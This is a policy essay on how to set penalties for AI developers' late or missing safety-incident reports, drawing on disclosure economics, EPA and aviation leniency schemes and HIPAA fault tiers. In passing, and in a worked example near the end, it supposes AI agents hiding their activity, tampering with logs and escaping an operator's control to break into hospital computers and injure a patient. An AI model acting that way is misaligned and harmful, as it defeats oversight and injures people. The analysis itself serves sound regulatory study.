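Courts may still find it hard to judge care fairly after something has gone wrong. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, contrasts judgments made in hindsight with the position of businesses that must design systems for events they don't yet know about. The problem is acute for AI developers because the missing check will look obvious once investigators have explained how an agent hid its activity. A fair test would depend on what the developer knew beforehand, including any warnings from its own researchers and any earlier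 cases of agents tampering with their logs. If the defence succeeded, the developer would owe no penalty, but it should still have to file the report.

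## Do penalties for silence make developers report more or test less?

Penalties can do either, depending on which failures they cover. If a developer can be fined only for not reporting incidents it knows about, it has a financial reason not to look for more. If it can also be fined for not reporting incidents that a careful company would have found, it has a reason to look, but the fine may have to exceed $100 million to outweigh the cost of bad news. Studies of American polluters suggest that companies will report their own violations, though mostly minor ones, in return for lower penalties. Nobody appears to have measured either effect among AI developers.

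### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that, in ordinary product markets, a seller will choose to stay ignorant about its product only if the law makes it disclose what it learns. Without such a law, buyers assume that a seller who can easily test has done so and would announce a good result, so they treat silence as bad news. This pushes sellers to test and publish. A disclosure law gives the seller an innocent explanation for silence, because buyers can believe that a law-abiding company that publishes nothing has run no tests.

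Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added testing costs that vary between firms. Some firms then don't test even when disclosure is voluntary, so those with bad results can stay silent and pass for firms that didn't test.

In an invented example, half of all AI models are safe and half are risky. A developer earns $100 million from a model that buyers know is safe, $40 million from one they know is risky, and $70 million from one they know nobody has tested. If developers must disclose their results, a test is equally likely to lead to $100 million or $40 million. The average is $70 million, the same as without testing, so nobody pays for a test.

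Suppose instead that developers may keep quiet, and that half of them can test for less than $20 million. Out of every four developers, two don't test, one gets a good result and publishes it, and one gets a bad result and hides it. Buyers can't tell the three silent developers apart, so each earns the average of $70 million, $70 million and $40 million, which is $60 million. A developer that tests earns either $100 million or $60 million, for an average of $80 million before the cost of testing. That is $20 million more than it would earn without testing, so half the developers test. The public learns the truth about one model in four, compared with none under the disclosure duty, but buyers overpay for the model whose developer hid a bad result.

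In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a firm that must disclose its test results still gets some value from testing because it can adjust its price to the result. Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, but mandatory disclosure reveals bad results and stops buyers from suspecting that firms without test results are hiding bad ones.

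The case for letting companies keep quiet is weaker for dangerous AI than for most products. In the model, the harm falls on buyers, who can protect themselves by not buying. A catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who weren't buyers, so hiding a bad result could do far more harm than not publishing a good one.

Polinsky and Shavell also found that the two disclosure rules work equally well if a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, because buyers who are sure of compensation don't need to know the risk. This is strict liability for harm, not for a missing report, and it would not solve the problem if a catastrophe cost more than the developer could pay.

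Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who are allowed to hide bad results have too much incentive to investigate, since part of what they gain is an advantage over buyers. In that model, requiring disclosure is desirable. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a disclosure duty no longer produces the ideal result if sellers know more than buyers even before investigating, as a developer that trained the model itself usually does.

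One way to keep developers from testing less is to require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can perfectly control how much firms investigate, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. Their example is an American rule that requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a developer that wants fewer awkward results to publish can promise fewer tests in its framework.

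Companies that monitor their own staff face a related problem. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out that monitoring employees deters some crimes but uncovers others, for which the company may then be punished. If the second effect is stronger, a higher fine can lead the company to monitor less. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains that Arlen's solution was to base the company's fine on how well it had monitored.

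Arlen and Kraakman (1997) would still make a company pay a substantial "residual" penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, to make up for the cases that nobody detects. For $30 million of harm and a 30% chance of detection, the penalty would be $100 million.

### When does monitoring pay?

The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 10% chance of causing a reportable incident. Monitoring costs $2 million and always detects an incident if one happens. Disclosing an incident costs the developer $30 million in lost customers, lawsuits and staff time. If the developer doesn't monitor, outsiders find an incident 30% of the time, and the developer loses the same $30 million.

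With monitoring, the expected cost is $2 million plus 10% of $30 million, or $5 million. Without it, there is a 3% chance that an incident happens and outsiders find it, so the expected cost is $0.9 million. If the law requires reports only of known incidents, the developer saves $4.1 million by not monitoring. Under SB 53, a developer that doesn't monitor might breach its own framework, but it wouldn't miss the reporting deadline unless a court found it wilfully blind to the incident.

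Suppose the law also penalises a developer for incidents it should have detected. The developer pays this fine only in the 3% of cases where there is an incident and outsiders find it. Monitoring becomes financially worthwhile once 3% of the combined cost of disclosure and the fine reaches $5 million. That requires a combined cost of about $167 million, of which the fine makes up about $137 million.

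A $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53, would raise the expected cost of not monitoring from $900,000 to $930,000. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of turnover could be enough for a large developer, since it exceeds $137 million once annual turnover reaches about $4.6 billion.

The fine needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row in the table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Fine at which monitoring pays |
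|---|---|
| No change | $137 million |
| Outsiders find 60% of incidents | $53 million |
| Disclosure costs $15 million if the developer reports the incident itself | $87 million |
| Disclosure costs nothing if the developer reports the incident itself | $37 million |
| Early detection saves the developer $20 million per incident | $70 million |
| The fine is for not monitoring, and an audit always catches this | $4.1 million |

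The fine in the last row is much smaller than the others because, even without an incident, an auditor can check whether the developer is monitoring. The developer then faces the fine every time it fails to monitor, instead of 3% of the time. Even this fine exceeds the $3 million maximum under Illinois's audit law.

A modest penalty for accidentally reporting late hardly affects a developer's decision to monitor for incidents. If a developer that monitors has a 5% chance of accidentally filing its report late, a $1 million penalty adds only $5,000 to the expected cost of each release. The $30 million cost of disclosure discourages monitoring far more. But a $137 million penalty with no exception for accidental lateness would add $685,000. The larger the penalty, the more important it is to exempt developers that looked for incidents and made an honest mistake in reporting them.

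### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is the value of fixing the fault. A developer that notices an escaped agent early can stop it before it does more damage and correct the same weakness in its next model. If this saves the company $41 million per incident, monitoring pays for itself without a fine. Customers and courts may also be harsher on a company that outsiders expose than on one that comes forward. If exposure cost the company $167 million instead of $30 million, no fine would be necessary either.

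Developers monitor more than the basic example predicts. Anthropic reviewed its evaluation runs and OpenAI counted its losses of control, which suggests that both companies had reasons to look for problems, but not that they looked as hard as the public would want.

The example also assumes that a developer reports every incident it finds. Once it knows about an incident, reporting costs a certain $30 million, while hiding it costs, on average, 30% of the sum of $30 million and any fine. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if the fine for hiding exceeds $70 million. A $1 million penalty would not stop a company that cared only about money from hiding the incident.

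Most people don't calculate in this way. In an experiment described in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012), participants did a production task and reported their own accidents. Reporting was compulsory for some and voluntary for others. Dishonesty was common in both groups, but participants reported more accidents when they had to. A legal duty may therefore increase reporting by more than the fine alone would suggest. The experiment is less useful for predicting whether a company will pay to find incidents it doesn't yet know about.

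The calculation covers only the developer's costs. If monitoring prevents more than $20 million of harm to other people per incident, its benefit to society exceeds its $2 million cost, even when the developer loses money on it.

### Lower penalties for companies that come forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that the state can charge companies less for reporting themselves without making violations cheaper. To do this, it should charge a self-reporter roughly what the company could expect to pay if it kept quiet.

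A developer realises on day 60 that it forgot to file a report. If the penalty is $1 million and the state has a 30% chance of discovering the violation, staying silent costs the developer $300,000 on average. If it can come forward and pay slightly less than that, it has a reason to do so. The violation still costs about as much as before, so the discount doesn't encourage carelessness. The state saves the cost of an investigation, and a company that dislikes risk avoids a gamble. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can reduce the harm, for example after a toxic spill.

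The discount should shrink as the chance of discovery rises. In this example, a company that comes forward when the state has little evidence would get 70% off its penalty, but one that confesses when investigators are 90% likely to catch it anyway would get only 10% off. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty in both cases, although an attorney general could settle for less.

A state can reduce its own penalty, but it can't prevent customers from leaving or victims from suing. Even if reporting were free, monitoring in the earlier example would cost $2 million, more than the $0.9 million expected cost of not monitoring. Leniency alone therefore can't make monitoring pay. It works better combined with a fine for careless failure to detect, which would then have to reach only $37 million. Keeping reports confidential would have some of the same effect as leniency by making disclosure cheaper.

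Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why some people don't report their violations even when leniency is available. The reduction in penalty may be too small, they may underestimate the risk of getting caught, or they may correctly believe that the risk is low. Others don't know they have done anything wrong. A firm may not realize that a chemical it uses is regulated, for example, and leniency can't persuade it to report a violation it hasn't noticed. Pfaff and Sanchirico observe that in Kaplow and Shavell's model, everyone knows about their own violations without investigating.

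Pfaff and Sanchirico had earlier proposed a scheme that does reward investigation. The regulator would reduce a company's fine to the extent that the company's own audit had helped reveal the violation, even if the company had not disclosed it. The company would then lose nothing by investigating. This makes sense for pollution, where a company can find a leak, repair it and tell no one. It works poorly when the violation is the failure to disclose, because a developer that found an incident and hid it would get a smaller fine for having kept good records.

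### What happened when the EPA offered leniency

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run the best-studied scheme of this kind, its Audit Policy, since 1995. An EPA fine has one part based on how serious the violation was and another that takes away what the company gained from it. Under the rules as revised in 2000, the agency waives all of the first part if a company finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. If the company found the violation in some other way, the agency waives 75% of that part. In both cases it still collects what the company gained. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

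*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention to other facilities. An earlier version (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 self-reporting facilities with others in the same industries that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two preceding years. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities.

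After reporting themselves, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison suggested they would otherwise have had, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. They also received 17% fewer inspections. The benefits were concentrated among facilities with clean recent records, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by only 7% at facilities with recent violations, which could easily have been chance, and inspectors visited those facilities about as often as before.

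The matching makes this better evidence than a simple comparison, but a facility that had just hired a more careful manager might both report itself and spill less. The figures on releases also come from the facilities' own reports. Every facility in the study could use the Audit Policy, so the results can't show how many would have reported themselves without a lower penalty. They support the narrower conclusion that, for a company with a good record, an admission is a sign that it will take care in future.

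Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies mostly used the EPA's Audit Policy to admit failures to report or keep records. They compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with ordinary EPA enforcement. Such failures made up 91.5% of the violations under the policy, but only 17% of those that the agency found through its standard administrative procedures. The average fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 under the policy and $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases. In one case, the telephone company GTE admitted 600 violations, and 511 of them were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

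One explanation is that the discount depends on how much the company gained from the violation. A company with a 30% chance of getting caught saves money by confessing only if the agency waives more than 70% of the fine. GTE had gained just $52,264 from its failures over the batteries, so the agency could waive $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine. A factory that had saved millions by not buying pollution equipment would get a much smaller discount. Companies may also have admitted minor violations to distract inspectors from serious ones, though Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this.

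These results are disappointing for an environmental agency that wants to stop pollution, but more encouraging for anyone interested in forgotten reports, because companies mostly confessed to those. With a similar discount for AI developers, penalties would also vary with motive without regulators having to investigate it. A developer that merely forgot to file a report gained almost nothing, so its penalty would nearly disappear, while one that stayed silent to protect a product launch would still have to give up the profit.

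Other studies differ on whether self-auditing helps. Boston College's *Allowing companies limited privilege for self-reporting emissions reduces pollution* (2013) describes research on manufacturers in which lower penalties for firms that audited and reported themselves reduced both pollution and inspections. But in 2011 the economists Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford found that audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous-waste producers in Michigan. The studies covered different periods and kinds of pollution, so both findings could be correct. Studies also differ on whether inspections and enforcement lead companies to use the Audit Policy, which matters because Kaplow and Shavell's scheme depends on a credible threat of getting caught.

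### Confidential reporting in aviation

Since the mid-1970s, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who filed a report can still avoid a fine or licence suspension, provided the pilot filed it within 10 days of the violation or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

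The scheme removes the punishment, but the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. People in aviation submit tens of thousands of reports a year, but it is unclear how many they would submit without this protection. According to a 2004 review by congressional auditors, which Toffel and Short cite, the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring how well the system worked.

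This scheme protects individuals. For airlines and other companies, the FAA has a separate policy under which it normally forgoes a civil penalty if a company promptly discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation and fixes the cause. Southwest Airlines misused this policy in March 2007, when it disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft but kept flying them for about another week. The FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year. A regulator can still penalize a company that does this if leniency depends on a prompt repair as well as a prompt report.

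Denmark offers more direct evidence that protection can increase reporting. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them immunity and confidentiality if they reported in time. Failure to report remained punishable. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from lesser events that controllers had not previously reported. Comparing the two years can't separate the effect of immunity from that of the new duty, but it does show that the two can work together.

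EU Regulation 376/2014, the aviation rule discussed earlier, applied a similar combination across Europe. Staff such as pilots and engineers must report listed events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and their employer then has 72 hours to inform the authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must normally send preliminary findings within 30 days and final ones within three months. Because the full explanation is due later, an organisation can meet its first deadline while acknowledging that it is still uncertain about what happened.

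AI developers could copy aviation's protection for individuals without weakening the penalty on the company. An engineer who mistakenly logged a real incident as test noise is often the first person able to correct the record. If admitting the mistake could end the engineer's career, the company may never learn that it has an incident to report.

### How much of this applies to a few AI developers?

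The statistical evidence comes from thousands of facilities and reports, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and one release in ten leads to a reportable incident, for a total of two incidents a year. If a new penalty raised the share that developers reported from half to three quarters, researchers would need about 58 incidents before the change and 58 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance threshold. That would take 29 years before the change and 29 years after it, even if researchers knew about every unreported incident.

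The research on AI incident reporting discussed earlier doesn't fill this gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* did not test its prediction that sanctions would improve companies' procedures. Researchers also can't calculate what share of incidents developers report until they agree on what counts as one incident.

The terms of the older schemes also fit AI law badly. The Audit Policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, but most categories of critical safety incident under SB 53 require an injury, a death or worse. The policy also excludes violations found through legally required monitoring. If a state copied that exclusion and made monitoring compulsory, developers would lose the penalty discount for most of the incidents their monitors found.

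Confidentiality is also harder to provide for AI developers. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. Even without a name, a report about an unreleased model that broke out of a cybersecurity test could identify its developer to anyone who follows the industry. So if a state published reports without names, the $30 million cost of disclosure in the example might fall only slightly.

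One advantage of having so few companies is that a state could afford to check every year whether each of five developers was reading its logs, whereas the EPA could never station an inspector at each of 20,000 facilities. With these checks, the state would rely less on outsiders to find incidents and could encourage monitoring with a much smaller fine.

The older evidence would be more relevant if AI reporting rules covered less serious events as well as catastrophes. Few if any of the dozens of incidents that Manifold Security logged and OpenAI reported to California would meet SB 53's threshold, but many resemble the minor errors that pilots and air traffic controllers report. Leniency for such events would carry little risk, and officials would receive enough reports to learn whether it worked.

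## How could a penalty for an unintended failure be calculated?

A regulator could base the penalty on the information the public lost, charging a base amount plus a sum for each day of delay, then adjust the total for the company's degree of fault. The American health-privacy law HIPAA works roughly like this. The maximum penalties in AI law distinguish less between honest and dishonest developers. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, California and New York set the same $1 million maximum for a reasonable misjudgement as for deliberate delay. The EU excuses a reasonable misjudgement but sets the same $600 million maximum for carelessness as for deliberate delay.

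For an unintended failure, an order to correct the record or repair the reporting system will often do more good than a larger fine.

### The parts of a penalty

The US Department of Health and Human Services enforces dozens of disclosure duties, and its list of penalties includes almost every component a penalty could have. The amounts below, most of which are maximums, come from *Penalty adjustment and table* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

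| Part of the penalty | What it mainly follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | Purpose of the rule | $1,227 for a nursing home's first missed infection report |
| Growth with delay | Purpose, if it starts at the deadline | $15,107 a day for a missing clinical-trial result, starting 30 days after notice |
| Severity of the risk hidden | Purpose | $288,655 for not reporting a suspected crime in a care home, or $432,981 if the silence made the harm worse |
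| Size of the company | Neither, but it keeps the penalty noticeable | $342 a day for a hospital with up to 30 beds that doesn't publish its prices, $6,277 a day for one with more than 550 |
| Fault | Blame | $14,432 for a drug maker that fails to report a doctor's stake in the company, $144,329 if it does so knowingly |
| Repetition | Both | $614 more for each further missed infection report |
| Self-correction | Both | No HIPAA penalty for many violations corrected within 30 days |

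A daily charge can reflect either the purpose of disclosure or the company's blame, depending on when it starts. If it starts at the deadline, it measures how long the authority went without the information. If it starts only after a warning, as with clinical trials, it mostly penalises companies that ignore the regulator. For breaches of certain drug-safety rules, the penalty starts at $377,701 for the first 30 days after written notice and doubles every 30 days, up to $1,510,803 per period. Doubling makes sense when a company defies the regulator, but it is poorly suited to early warning, because the first days of delay usually matter most.

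A rule for health insurers offers a compromise. Insurers must report how much of their premium income they spend on care, and eCFR's *Amount of penalty* sets a daily penalty for violations. The penalty does not cover days when nobody responsible knew of the failure or would have known with reasonable diligence, according to the text published by J. J. Keller (2026). An insurer that carelessly overlooks a failure is therefore charged for the same days as one that knowingly hides it.

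Severity is harder to measure. The care-home penalty rises only if the failure to report made things worse, which an AI regulator could rarely prove. The regulator could more easily judge severity by how dangerous the incident turned out to be, but that would penalise a developer for facts it could not have known when it decided not to report. A fairer measure is how dangerous the incident would have looked to a competent developer at the time.

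Revenue is an imperfect measure of size. Much of a large technology company's revenue may have nothing to do with AI, while a new company can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 partly addresses this by covering any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

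Regulators can also judge fault without investigating anyone's state of mind. Under the tobacco rules in the health department's list, a shop without an approved staff training programme can owe $365 for a first violation and $727 for a second, while a shop with one owes nothing for the first and up to $365 for the second. An AI law could set a lower maximum for developers whose incident procedures had passed an outside check before anything went wrong. This would reward care that an official can verify, although a company can have a good procedure and still ignore it.

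### HIPAA's four tiers

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect patients' data. They must report data breaches. eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* divides violations into four tiers.

| State of mind | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Yearly maximum in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
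| Did not know of the violation, and would not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 | About $36,500 |
| Knew or should have known, but without wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 | About $146,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | About $365,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The department set these amounts on 28 January 2026 in its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (HHS, 2026). They remain current because the White House budget office cancelled the next adjustment in April (Federal Register, 2026). Formally, every tier has the same yearly maximum of $2,190,294 for identical violations, but in 2019 the department announced that it would use lower yearly limits for the first three tiers. The last column shows those limits adjusted for inflation.

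"Wilful neglect" covers both conscious failure and reckless indifference, so a hospital that knows its alerts go unread can fall into the same tier as one that hides a breach. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Within a tier, the department considers factors such as the harm, the duration, and the company's record and finances.

The lowest tier covers mistakes about the law as well as the facts, because the test is whether the company knew it was *violating a provision*. A hospital that reasonably concluded that the law required no report could therefore qualify for that tier. SB 53 has no equivalent for a failure to report.

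The department also cannot penalise a company if the violation did not involve wilful neglect and the company corrected it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The department can extend this deadline, and if the company misses the extended date, the department can still waive any part of the penalty that would be excessive. If the violation did involve wilful neglect, correcting it doesn't remove the penalty but reduces the minimum to a fifth.

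Thirty days is too long to wait for reports of some AI incidents. A developer that overlooked New York's 72-hour deadline could take another month to file and still owe nothing, even if the danger continued. Lawmakers could copy the defence but allow only a few days for incident reports, keeping the 30 days for omissions from published documents.

A HIPAA case also led to a payment for late reporting that was apparently unintended. The hospital network Presence Health discovered in October 2013 that operating-room schedules with details of 836 patients were missing. It told the health department 101 days later, although the limit was 60, and blamed miscommunication among its staff. In 2017 it agreed to pay $475,000 and improve its procedures. The settlement also covered late notices to the patients and the media, so the amount isn't the penalty for a single late report. Still, the case shows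 that a regulator with fault-based tiers can collect a substantial sum for a delay that seems to have been an honest mistake.

### California laws that charge less for honest mistakes

California already has several ways to reduce a penalty when a company did not mean to break the law. Under its organic-food rules, the maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, or $2,500 if the official in charge finds the violation was not intentional, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 110915*. The amount depends partly on how seriously the violation affected the law's purposes. For a minor first offence, the official can issue a notice instead of a penalty.

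The California Consumer Privacy Act originally set a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. Both amounts have since risen with inflation. The state's privacy agency may also give a company time to correct a violation, and it can consider lack of intent, among other factors, when deciding whether to do so.

These two designs give different results when nobody can tell what a company intended, as happened with Cruise. The organic-food company faces the full maximum unless the official finds that it acted without intent, while the company accused of a privacy violation faces the lower maximum unless the state shows intent. The organic-food design is the better one to apply to AI developers, because they hold the messages and logs that would show their reasons.

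A third design comes from the state's air-pollution law, which makes a polluter strictly liable for a modest daily penalty. Under one provision, if the state seeks more than $5,000 a day, the polluter can avoid the larger penalty by proving that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently. A similar rule for AI would let the state collect a small penalty for any late report without arguing about fault. The two sides would argue about fault only when the penalty was large enough to justify it.

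### One late report with three explanations

Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion sells an AI agent that escapes its operator's control, gets into a hospital's computers and interrupts a treatment, seriously injuring a patient. The danger ends the same day. The developer has never filed a late report before, and in every version of this example it files this one on day 55.

- **No monitoring:** Two teams each assumed that the other was watching the agents, so nobody was. The hospital alerts the developer on day 53.
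- **Honest misjudgement:** Staff find the break-in on day 0 but reasonably conclude that an unrelated fault at the hospital injured the patient. On day 53 a second review of the same evidence reaches the opposite conclusion.
- **Deliberate delay:** Executives know on day 0 that they must report the incident, but hold the report back until they have launched a product.

| System | No monitoring | Honest misjudgement | Deliberate delay |
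|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing for lateness; up to $1 million if it broke its own framework | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | Nothing for lateness; up to $1 million if it broke its own framework | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | Up to $600 million | Nothing, if the judgement was reasonable | Up to $600 million |
| HIPAA amounts | $58,440 to about $146,000 | Nothing | $2.19 million |
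| HIPAA proportions, with a $600 million maximum | Up to $40 million | Nothing | Up to $600 million |

California and New York do not distinguish the honest misjudgement from the deliberate delay, unless a judge treats fault as part of "severity". The developer that misjudged the incident could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident, but if that argument failed, it would face the same maximum penalty as the dishonest developer. The developer without monitoring may fare best, because its reporting period began only when the hospital called.

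California's $1 million penalty is 0.005% of this developer's annual revenue, the amount it takes in every 26 minutes. The same share of a $60,000 salary would be $3.

The EU's requirement of negligence or intent protects the developer that made a reasonable misjudgement. The developer without monitoring is worse off in the EU than in the United States, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. The Commission could therefore treat the lack of monitoring as negligent even though the developer reported promptly once it knew. The maximum fine is the same for this carelessness as for deliberate delay, so any difference between the two fines would depend on how grave the Commission considered each breach.

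Only the HIPAA-style scale gives each version a different range. If a report is due 15 days after a careful company would have found the incident, each report is 40 days late. HIPAA similarly treats a data breach as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it. The developer without monitoring falls into the second tier and owes at least $1,461 a day. The dishonest developer falls into the top tier, owes at least $73,011 a day and reaches the yearly maximum after 30 days. The mistaken developer owes nothing because it corrected its violation two days after learning of it. The developer without monitoring would also fall into the top tier if its managers had known that nobody was watching the agents and had done nothing.

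HIPAA's actual amounts would be negligible for a company this large. The last row scales up HIPAA's yearly limits in proportion, so that the highest equals the EU's maximum. Even then, the $40 million for carelessness is well below the $137 million fine needed to make monitoring worth its cost in the earlier example. Lawmakers who wanted fines alone to produce monitoring would have to narrow the gap between the penalties for carelessness and concealment, or make careless companies easier to catch.

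A daily penalty does not distinguish an honest mistake from concealment either. The mistaken developer and the dishonest one are both 52 days late under New York's deadline, so each could owe $52 million at the $1 million a day proposed in RAISE Act 2.0. The House discussion draft released in June would also allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

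### Why a maximum is not a forecast

The developer could pay far less than any of these maximums, as the example of the unfined sponsors of clinical trials shows. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The full $600 million would be an odd fine for a first late report about a danger that had already passed.

Maximum penalties still matter in negotiations, because a company has little reason to settle for more than it could lose in court. They also limit the penalty a judge can impose in the worst case.

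A minimum fine makes the penalty much easier to predict. A federal bill promoted by Senator Josh Hawley would fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million for each day they failed to give the Department of Energy required information before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk. High minimums make sense for proven concealment, but they remove the discretion to impose lower fines on honest companies.

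### Orders that a company can't simply pay off

People may treat a fine that is too small as a fee for breaking the rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service. Late collections stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

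Unlike a parent, an AI developer is harmed more by a public finding that it broke a safety law than by the fine. A low fine wouldn't lead anyone to choose to make an honest mistake, but managers might decide that an occasional $1 million penalty is cheaper than a monitoring team. One answer is to raise the fine, and another is to require something that the company can't avoid by paying. The EU's AI Act allows countries to use "warnings and non-monetary measures", as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 99 AI Act* shows, though that provision does not cover the Commission's fines for general-purpose models.

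When a company honestly omits something from a published document, the natural response is to require a correction, and HIPAA offers a model. The health department can close a case informally once the company has completed a corrective action plan, according to the eCFR. New York's original RAISE bill expressly let the attorney general seek court orders as well as penalties (Willkie, 2025). That power could have been used to require corrections, but lawmakers dropped it, and the final penalty clause mentions only money. The state's AI office may still adopt rules that require more information after an incident, under the text published by the New York State Senate.

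Publishing a forgotten test score takes almost no work, but reconstructing an incident from incomplete logs can take engineers weeks, and a full account might reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Developers can already redact published documents for those reasons, and a regulator could ask to see the full version in confidence. Ordering a correction achieves less when an incident report is late, because the company has usually filed it by the time the regulator acts. The order should then require the company to explain the delay and fix its cause.

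Publicizing a penalty costs the state little and can hurt a company more than a fine. When a HIPAA penalty becomes final, the health department must tell the public and the relevant licensing bodies why it imposed the penalty. An AI regulator could name the developer, the missed deadline and the cause without describing the incident, which would protect most secrets. But readers may remember only that a company broke a safety law, so publicity could punish an honest mistake almost as heavily as dishonesty. It would also make companies less willing to come forward. A regulator could reduce both problems by not naming companies that promptly reported and corrected their own honest mistakes.

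An independent audit is most useful when nobody knows why a report was late. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days for their review. RAISE Act 2.0 would instead require examiners licensed by the state. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that create standards for AI audits and a registry of auditors. A state could use such auditors to check a developer's records after an unexplained delay.

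Auditors need access to unreleased models and security details, so a leak could do damage. Strict confidentiality reduces that risk but prevents outsiders from judging the audit. Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it. The House draft would shield auditors from liability, which might attract more firms but would weaken one reason to be thorough. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, so there may be too few competent auditors at first. Auditing one developer after a failure would require fewer auditors than auditing every developer each year, but it would miss companies whose failures nobody had noticed.

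Required monitoring directly addresses the cause of the first developer's failure. It would not help the mistaken developer, whose staff found the incident at once but needed clearer guidance on what to report. Monitoring also costs money, produces false alarms, and may expose customers' private conversations to more people. If a regulator prescribes particular checks, they may be out of date within months. The regulator could instead set a target, such as requiring staff to find, within a day, most of the harmless simulated break-ins planted in a developer's logs. A company that failed would have to improve its system. The regulator would also learn something about how careful the company is, which it could not learn from a fine.

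RAISE Act 2.0 would go much further by letting New York's AI office limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. For a $20 billion company, such a limit could cost far more than any fine in the table except the EU's. It may be a reasonable way to deal with a dangerous model, but it would be a disproportionate response to a late report about a danger that had ended.
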